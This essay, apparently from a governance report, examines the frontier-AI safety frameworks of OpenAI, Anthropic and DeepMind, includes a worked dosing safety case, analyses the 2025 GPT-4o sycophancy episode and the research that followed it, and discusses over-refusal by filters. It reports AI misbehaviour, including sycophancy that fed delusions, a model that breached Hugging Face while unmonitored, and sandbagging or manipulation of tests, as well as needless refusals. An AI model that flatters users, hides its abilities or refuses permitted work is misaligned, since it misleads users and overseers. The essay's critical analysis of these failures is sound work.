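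If a model reaches the High capability threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. At the Critical threshold, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards suffice and makes a recommendation, but it has no veto because OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation. Only the board's committee can hold back a release that management wants.

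OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. OpenAI treated the model as dangerous enough to need extra protection, added the protection and released it. Crossing a threshold does not usually prevent a model's release.

The Critical gate had its first real test on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model called Astra. OpenAI's framework called for halting further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused, for about two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares models for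 deployment, and put its largest training run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

So the gate slowed OpenAI down, but it is harder to say whether the pause amounted to the halt in the written rule. In April 2025 the framework had a Critical threshold but no finished standard for the safeguards. OpenAI appears to have finished the standard once it had a model that needed it, and it then judged its own compliance. Britain's nuclear regulator would have wanted the standard finished before there was such a model.

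A threshold also fails if nobody notices that a model has crossed it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. The measurements may also be unreliable because OpenAI releases models so often that it relies on quick, automated tests, which it checks with occasional deeper studies. A model may also perform differently in a test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging when the model hides an ability. When OpenAI suspects sandbagging, it assumes a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

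### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic used to have a stricter rule. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, arguing that one company's pause might leave less careful competitors in the lead.

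Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July 2026, covers models that help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, and models given enough access to commit sabotage. It also sets a threshold for the automation of AI research, which Anthropic will consider crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause.

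At each threshold, the policy recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet several of these recommendations but does not guarantee it. It has a firmer duty to publish Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. This test differs from OpenAI's. A developer could conclude that a risk is still substantial but worth taking, and readers of the Risk Report would have to judge whether that is right.

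The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the "central principle is trust", since Anthropic can change the policy at any time. But he sees value in the Risk Reports and in the points at which executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto big advances in capability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses.

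Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. When a model reaches a level that concerns misuse, the developers write a safety case, and an internal governance body has to find it adequate before an external release. OpenAI's release rule centres on safeguards, while Anthropic's centres on published reports.

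| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stronger protection | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, commit sabotage or automate AI research | Critical capability levels, including one for harmful manipulation |
| What the company must have | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Its own planned protections and a Risk Report | A safety case before external release |
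| Who signs off | Management, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Executives, with the board and Trust involved in big advances, on thezvi's reading | An internal governance body |
| Who can overrule | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board and, for big advances, the Trust | Senior management |

In all three companies, the people who approve a release work for the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body above management with some independence. These bodies matter more than the exact wording of the thresholds, because the person signing off can interpret terms such as "sufficiently", "strong" and "adequate" to suit a launch.

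### Harms to ordinary users

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and *Preparedness Framework* both leave out the mistakes that most users are likely to encounter. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is a much higher bar than the *Frontier Governance Framework* sets. OpenAI keeps both documents and acknowledges that their definitions of catastrophic risk may differ.

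Size is only one of five conditions a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it this way. There must also be a plausible path to the harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. And it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Wrong medical advice fails the "net new" condition, because people could get it from bad websites long before chatbots existed. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would probably fail the last condition, because it builds up slowly and a company can change the product in the meantime.

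There is a reasonable case for these exclusions. OpenAI wants the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safety work deals with lesser harms. Anthropic likewise leaves lesser harms to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. A company can also undo a bad update, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen once it has been released. In April 2025, OpenAI took about a day to return ChatGPT to its previous version.

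But the parent who followed wrong dosage advice cannot undo it either, and a slow harm may never cause an incident alarming enough for the company to restore the old version. For ordinary harms, the main check before release is the product review, but OpenAI's 2025 account of it gave neither a pass mark nor the name of the person who decides. A short list of these harms, with a limit for each and someone responsible for enforcing it, would help most users more than revising the bioweapons threshold again.

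### A small safety case

A safety case could supply those limits. Suppose its top claim is that a company's chatbot is acceptably safe for parents who ask, in English, how much paracetamol to give a child at home. This claim specifies the users, the task and the setting, and does not cover other medicines or nurses on a ward. The team then divides it into smaller claims that it can support with evidence. The figures below are invented.

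| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption about users |
|---|---|---|
| Given the right facts, the chatbot states a safe dose | 3,000 test conversations in which pharmacists found no dangerous dose | Real parents ask much as the test parents did |
| The chatbot catches wrong or missing facts before it answers | Tests with impossible weights and missing product strengths; a study of 200 parents | Parents read the chatbot's question and correct their mistake |
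| Someone who poses as a parent to plan an overdose learns nothing dangerous | A comparison with the leaflet in the packet; conversations in which testers try to extract more | That person could easily read the leaflet anyway |
| The chatbot stays safe after launch | The same tests on every update; a review of reported errors | Parents or doctors report errors when they happen |

An argument must connect the evidence to the claim. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So the 3,000 clean tests support the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. If parents ask a million such questions a year, that still allows for up to 1,000 dangerous answers. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests.

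The calculation also assumes that test conversations resemble real ones. Suppose the study of 200 parents finds that four type the child's weight in pounds when the chatbot expects kilograms. A 12-kilogram child weighs about 26 pounds, and a chatbot that reads this as 26 kilograms will recommend more than twice the intended dose. Four in 200 is 2%, twenty times the limit the team had just established for the model's own errors. The main danger then lies in how people use the chatbot, even if its arithmetic is perfect.

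The remedy is a design change, such as asking parents to confirm a weight that is implausible for the child's age. The team then has to test the new version with tired parents, some of whom will tap "yes" without reading. This user research is safety evidence. A safety team without designers would have missed the largest error in the case.

Safety cases for severe risks have the same structure but rest on different kinds of claim. The easiest claim to defend is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' limitations had until then made it confident they were safe to release. Once a model has such an ability, as Astra does, the developer must argue instead that safeguards will hold against determined attackers and that the model itself will not misuse the ability. Anthropic does not guarantee the second claim, partly because future models may be able to detect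 and manipulate tests.

### An aspiration, and its critics

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would be as thorough as safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star" and does not yet claim to write in full. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI warns that AI models will be harder to assure than aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that developers did not plan.

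Specialists in safety assurance have doubts about how AI researchers have borrowed safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that the argument for using them in AI rests on their record in other industries, including the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. If AI researchers use the name without the methods, they can't rely on that record.

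Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases often start too late. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Much of the AI literature instead describes testing a finished model to decide whether it is safe to deploy. They give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout the design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". For a chatbot, the equivalent decisions include what data to leave out of training and what behaviour to reward.

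They also find faults in the arguments themselves. One published example claims that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cites evidence, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. The paracetamol case would have the same fault if it cited 3,000 clean tests without explaining why they were enough. Feakins and colleagues add that a badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision someone has already made.

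Feakins and colleagues partly answer their own critique by acknowledging that some AI researchers briefly discuss the whole life of a system, and that one of the frameworks they criticise could extend to training decisions. OpenAI's September guidelines, published after the critique, apply to training before any release, which is where Feakins and colleagues wanted more attention. A stronger reply is that nobody designs a frontier model part by part. An engine maker can calculate the effects of a blade's thickness, but a developer who chooses data and rewards has to test the model to discover what it has learned. Safety assurance for AI must therefore rely more on testing than it does in aviation.

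This seems true, but it explains the weak evidence more than it excuses it. If developers cannot predict what training will produce, they have all the more reason to record their choices, test at intervals during the run, and stop when a result surprises them. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects, by contrast, that writing safety cases harms clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. The disagreement is partly about incentives, because a team whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. A good reviewer would ask how the team tried to disprove its own argument.

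### Can a model be safe apart from its use?

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, makes a more basic objection in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Dobbe draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as the result of interactions between technology, people and organisations. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, so it is a mistake to call a model safe by itself. The same model might be safe for a hospital pharmacist, who checks each dose against a reference book, and dangerous for a parent who has only the chatbot.

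In the paracetamol example, the largest error came from a misunderstanding between the parent and the chatbot. Testing the model alone could not have shown how often parents make that mistake. A company therefore needs new evidence before applying a safety case to a different group of users, however well the model scored the first time.

The best reply is that some dangers are present however a model is used. Astra's ability to find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems does not depend on what its developer intended it for. Someone who steals a model can choose how to use it, which is why Anthropic's thresholds cover theft as well as ordinary access. A developer also has to decide whether to train or release a model before it knows all the ways people will use it. Testing for dangerous abilities is the only practical way to make that decision, even though a good result does not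 show that any particular use is safe.

Dobbe's view still helps to explain the July breach, which began with a model's abilities but also depended on missing monitoring and on staff who resumed the tests after a server crashed. The two positions call for different documents: an assessment of abilities that stays with the model, and a safety case for each important use. A hospital that buys access to a model could write the safety case with the developer's help. When a parent uses ChatGPT at home, only OpenAI could write it, because no other organisation is providing the service.

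## What happens when users prefer the less safe model?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users who tried the update had liked it, and OpenAI gave that more weight than the concerns of some of its expert testers, who thought something was wrong. It had to withdraw the update within days because the model was flattering people, feeding their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

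Human-centred design and much of post-training depend on learning what users want. But users may like a model that serves them badly, so a company that trains on their approval can make its model worse.

### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes meant to help ChatGPT make better use of user feedback, its memory of earlier chats and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

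A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In its May 2 account, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases. The company called this an early assessment and did not give the weights of the signals or a test that isolated the effect of each change.

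The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI's written principles already discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The only sign of a problem was the expert testers' impression that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because people in the A/B test had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

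The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night staff tried to curb the model's flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account of May 2, it promised to let behaviour problems block a launch and admitted that it had paid too little attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Flattery can harm these users more than it harms someone who wants a spreadsheet formula.

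### How user feedback can outweigh candour

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how extra feedback can change a model. Suppose a user asks what ChatGPT thinks of a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. The main reward, which covers things like accuracy, scores the candid reply at 0.80 and the flattering one at 0.60. Users would rather hear that the plan is good, so the feedback signal scores the candid reply at 0.50 and the flattering one at 0.90. If feedback has weight *w* and the main reward has the rest, a reply's total score is:

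(1 − *w*) × main reward + *w* × user feedback

The candid reply therefore scores 0.80 − 0.30*w* and the flattering one 0.60 + 0.30*w*, so the flattering reply scores higher when *w* is greater than one third.

| Reply | Main reward | User feedback | Total if *w* = 0.2 | Total if *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training makes higher-scoring replies more likely, so raising *w* from 0.2 to 0.4 makes the model less candid and more flattering, even though users' tastes and the main reward have not changed.

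With the same numbers, two changes can pass their tests separately and fail together. Suppose each change gives a weight of 0.2 to a signal that favours the flattering reply. With either change alone, the candid reply wins by 0.08. With both, the combined weight is 0.4 and the flattering reply wins by 0.04.

A designer could help by making the candid reply kinder. If a more tactful version kept its 0.80 on the main reward and raised its user feedback from 0.50 to 0.80, the flattering reply would win only when *w* exceeded two thirds. The company could then give user feedback up to twice as much weight without favouring flattery. Real training mixes many more signals, and people may dislike some criticism however tactfully a chatbot puts it.

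### What OpenAI staff told reporters

Employees gave a more detailed account of the decision. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update. Staff called the one that did best in A/B testing "HH". Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and by then daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for his product team.

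The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH praised users too much and pushed too hard to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a much more specific warning than the one it described.

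Once HH was public, its most vocal users hated it. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but Altman publicly called the last couple of updates, including GG, too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose the model's gains in maths, science and coding.

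So the rollback removed the worst version but left a milder form of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that ChatGPT remained sycophantic with some people through the spring and summer. They identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it, three of whom died. These cases suggest that OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy well before April 2025, though they cannot show how far flattery caused each crisis. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

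### GPT-5, "Code Orange" and the end of GPT-4o

GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional ideas. In October, Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

Some users found the safer model colder and felt as if they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman said OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company made ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

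That month Turley also declared a "Code Orange" in an announcement to all employees. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley wrote that OpenAI was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

A company can attract more daily users without flattering them, for example by making its chatbot faster or more accurate, but HH also brought people back more often. A team with a daily-use target gets credit for increases won by flattery too, unless another measure penalises them.

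In December Altman declared a "code red" and asked for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to such signals, the Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on the users' choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff warned against overusing the signals, but engineers kept relying on them because the model was popular with users.

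OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, were still using it every day. That figure probably understates how many liked it, because GPT-4o was no longer the default. Its supporters complained that GPT-5.2, the newest model at the time, didn't connect with them in the same way, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage the relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it".

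### How much people like agreeable chatbots

The users who mourned GPT-4o were a small and vocal group, but ordinary participants have shown a similar preference in experiments. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 American adults briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user's views. Asked which they wanted to continue with, 54.6% picked the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Nearly half chose a different chatbot, so any single default style will disappoint many people.

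In another experiment, people rated a more accurate chatbot lower. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. It still scored lower for respect than the most sycophantic version (3.66 against 4.47 out of 5), and lower for satisfaction than the version with no special instructions (3.76 against 4.41).

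When 198 other people used the four versions to improve their own emails, the final emails did not differ detectably in quality. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people in the policy discussions disliked the disagreement itself or how the chatbot expressed it. The distinction matters to a design team because it can change a chatbot's manner without making the chatbot less accurate.

People can also feel they learn more from a chatbot they enjoy less. The Korean blog post *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those who talked to a validating chatbot enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again, while those who talked to a challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. A popular chatbot with its ordinary settings had much the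 same effects as the validating one.

There seems to be a limit to how much agreement people want. Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary model on respect, satisfaction or trust. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that when a chatbot was made more sycophantic, users rated it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that was weaker. This fits the public reaction to HH. A company that follows its users' tastes may therefore settle on a moderately flattering chatbot instead of an ever more flattering one.

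### What flattery does to judgement

The best-known evidence of harm concerns quarrels between people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma where online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat.

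After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to how they judged the conflict, nor did telling them whether a person or an AI had written the reply.

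These figures compare flattery with criticism, so part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, and found that one sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more or try less to see that person's side. Those outcomes differ from feeling right or being willing to apologise, so both results can be true, but the second is a reason not to attribute all of the effect Cheng and colleagues found to flattery.

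Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which those assigned a chatbot had up to 12 conversations with it. People given the sycophantic chatbot reported being slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those given the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with other people. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. The experiment used topics where approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the average effect in everyday use may be smaller.

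The facts a chatbot selects seem to affect people's political views more than its praise does. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which brief chats with sycophantic chatbots made participants' views more extreme and more certain. Participants saw these chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. One-sided facts explained the change in views, while validation explained why people enjoyed the chats. This suggests that a chatbot could give both sides and still be warm, though users who see disagreement as bias, as these participants did, would be less likely to trust it.

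Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the strongest evidence on the other side. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, an extra-sycophantic one or none at all. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, its advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected it to drive them apart.

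The extra-sycophantic chatbot reduced this benefit but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think users get useful information even from slanted advice, and correct for the slant when they are used to it. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less often.

The studies probably disagree partly because they looked at different kinds of decisions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the chatbot could be given the whole problem and often had facts to contribute. When someone describes a quarrel, the chatbot gets only that person's account and has no way to check it. Flattery looks more dangerous there, and OpenAI said it had overlooked this kind of personal advice.

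### How newer models score

A simple test for sycophancy is to ask the same question in opposite ways. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot either whether films are getting longer or whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to agree in both cases.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and reported that the models endorsed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, argues that this means percentage points, because people endorsed the action in 39% of cases and the highest-scoring model did so in 94%. On that reading, the models sided with the user nearly nine times in ten. In disputes where online commenters had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

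Those were mostly older models. Naveed and Fain's more recent tests of GPT-5.4-mini show how much a developer can change the scores with instructions alone.

| Instructions to the model | Validated the user | Accepted the user's framing | Cleared both sides of the same dispute | Gave correct answers after repeated pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 50% | 20% | 19% | 82% |
| None | 78% | 50% | 25% | 60% |
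| Be gently agreeable | 94% | 59% | 41% | 45% |
| Agree even at the expense of accuracy | 94% | 72% | 63% | 9% |

The last column shows results from tests in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. All four versions scored 53% to 54% on ordinary knowledge questions, so the agreeable ones were about as accurate without that pressure but accepted the wrong answer more easily under it. GPT-5.4-mini is smaller than OpenAI's flagship models, whose scores may differ.

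Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic than older ones. This counts against Futurism's prediction, made about OpenAI's "code red", that competition for users will make chatbots steadily more flattering. But the study covers only a model's first reply to a decision problem, and sycophancy may build up over a long personal conversation.

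Reducing sycophancy can take little effort. Lee also describes a simulation at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which an instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies that endorsed delusions by 73.8%. The greater obstacle for a company is that users may rate the improved chatbot lower, as participants did in Naveed and Fain's experiment.

### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

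Some people object that adults should be free to choose a flattering chatbot. OpenAI's staff had a similar argument in 2020 about Replika, an app that used the company's technology to give people artificial friends. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, was among those who thought this risky, while others said adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users from chatbots trained to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

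#keep4o, a campaign by GPT-4o's users, makes the same objection on their own behalf. It says that people relied on the model for professional, creative and clinical stability, and rejects the description of it as excessively flattering. It also accuses OpenAI of silently sending users to "safety models" without notice or consent.

The objection has less force when a company merely gives thumbs-up ratings less weight. Suppose a parent has already given a child some paracetamol and asks the chatbot to confirm that the dose was fine. The parent may give a reassuring answer a thumbs-up, but if the dose was too high, they would have wanted a correction. Reassurance is the parent's immediate preference, while their considered preference is what they would want after learning the facts and seeing the consequences. A company that trains only on immediate preferences shows little respect for the parent's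 choices. Ratings also leave out other people with an interest in the answer, such as the child in this example or the other person in a quarrel that a user asks about.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed more than 500,000 real Claude conversations that users had rated, looking for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs or take over personal decisions. Users approved of conversations with these signs more often than average. But approval was well below average when users had already acted on the chatbot's words or judgement in a way that did not reflect their own values, often with signs of regret. Some people had sent messages that Claude drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me".

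Users do not always regret harmful conversations, however. When they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, their approval stayed above average, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. Cases of actual harm were very rare in the data, so these comparisons rest on few conversations. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training. Overall, it neither favoured the risky answers, as users' ratings did, nor discouraged them.

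Returning to a chatbot is not good evidence of a considered preference either. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company tracks whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But people returned more to HH, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were keener to return to the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise. If OpenAI measures "long-term satisfaction" by how often people come back, it may repeat its mistake over a longer period.

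GPT-4o's remaining users are a harder case because they had tried the newer models and still wanted the old one months later. That looks much more like a considered preference than a quick tap on a button does, and a company can hardly dismiss it just because the attachment seems unwise. The company does not have to keep offering a model it considers unsafe, but it should tell people when it moves their conversation to another model and explain why. Giving notice takes little effort and answers that part of the campaign's complaint.

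Giving users choice and information helps, but probably not enough. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, most people chose the sycophantic chatbot even after trying the alternatives. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Those who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic fell into false beliefs much less often than those who didn't know, but generally still more often than when the chatbot made errors without flattering them. More encouragingly, Conlon and Schwardmann's frequent users seem to have learned to discount the flattery.

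A reasonable division would let users choose a chatbot's warmth, humour and bluntness, while the developer keeps control of its accuracy and its response to danger. The parent could then choose a gentle chatbot that still says the dose was too high. This would not satisfy someone who wants the chatbot to agree with them, and the developer would still decide what counts as accurate in disputes where the facts are unclear.

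Developers could also ask some users a week later whether they were glad of the advice. If these delayed ratings replaced the immediate ones in the earlier calculation, and were 0.75 for the candid reply and 0.45 for the flattering one, the candid reply would score higher at every weight. Delayed ratings would take longer to collect, fewer people would answer, and users who never discovered a mistake would still say they were satisfied. OpenAI would therefore still need testers who can spot what users miss, and would have to be willing to act on their judgement when the ratings look good.

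## How much do safeguards get in the way of legitimate use?

AI companies mainly use refusal training and filters to stop harmful requests. Both also cause over-refusal, such as turning away a parent who asks about paracetamol.

### How refusal training and filters work

Developers teach a model when to refuse during post-training. They give it examples of requests to decline and requests to answer, and reward the right choice. The model must then apply what it learned to requests the examples don't cover. It usually cannot check who is asking, so it relies on the topic, the wording and what users say about themselves. If developers penalise harmful answers much more heavily than needless refusals, the model learns to refuse when in doubt.

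A filter is a separate AI system, usually much cheaper to run than the chatbot, that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. An input filter checks the request before the chatbot replies, and an output filter checks the reply as the chatbot writes it. Developers set a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it. Anthropic trains its filters, which it calls classifiers, on examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow.

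Both methods stop harmless requests partly because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or for harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A filter that checks only the text cannot always distinguish such work from dangerous work that looks similar. Anthropic also keeps what it calls a safety margin, deliberately blocking some requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones.

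### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest (its false-positive rate). These numbers are invented, as is the better filter in the right-hand column.

| | False-positive rate of 0.5% | False-positive rate of 0.05% |
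|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 950 | 950 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 50 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | About 50,000 | About 5,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 1.9% | 16% |

The first filter blocks about 53 legitimate requests for every harmful one it stops. Even with the second, five out of six blocked requests are harmless. A block is therefore not good evidence that a user meant harm, and companies should be slow to suspend accounts because of one.

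The second filter has to be better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. If the company only raises the threshold on the first filter, it will also catch fewer harmful requests. Suppose this cuts the wrong blocks from 50,000 to 5,000 but lowers the catch rate from 95% to 80%. Then 45,000 more people get an answer and 150 more harmful requests get through, or one for every 300 people helped. That might be a good trade for a filter against crude insults, but few people would accept it for one against instructions for making a biological weapon.

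### What successive filters cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for filters designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of filters, one for requests and one for replies. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's website, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is 19 more refused conversations, so the figure is fairly imprecise. The filters also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

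A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared that design with three successors. The first reads the request and reply together. The second runs every exchange through a filter that needs little computation, and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that needs more. The third replaces the first filter with a probe, a simple calculation on the chatbot's internal activity, which adds almost no computation because the chatbot has already produced that activity.

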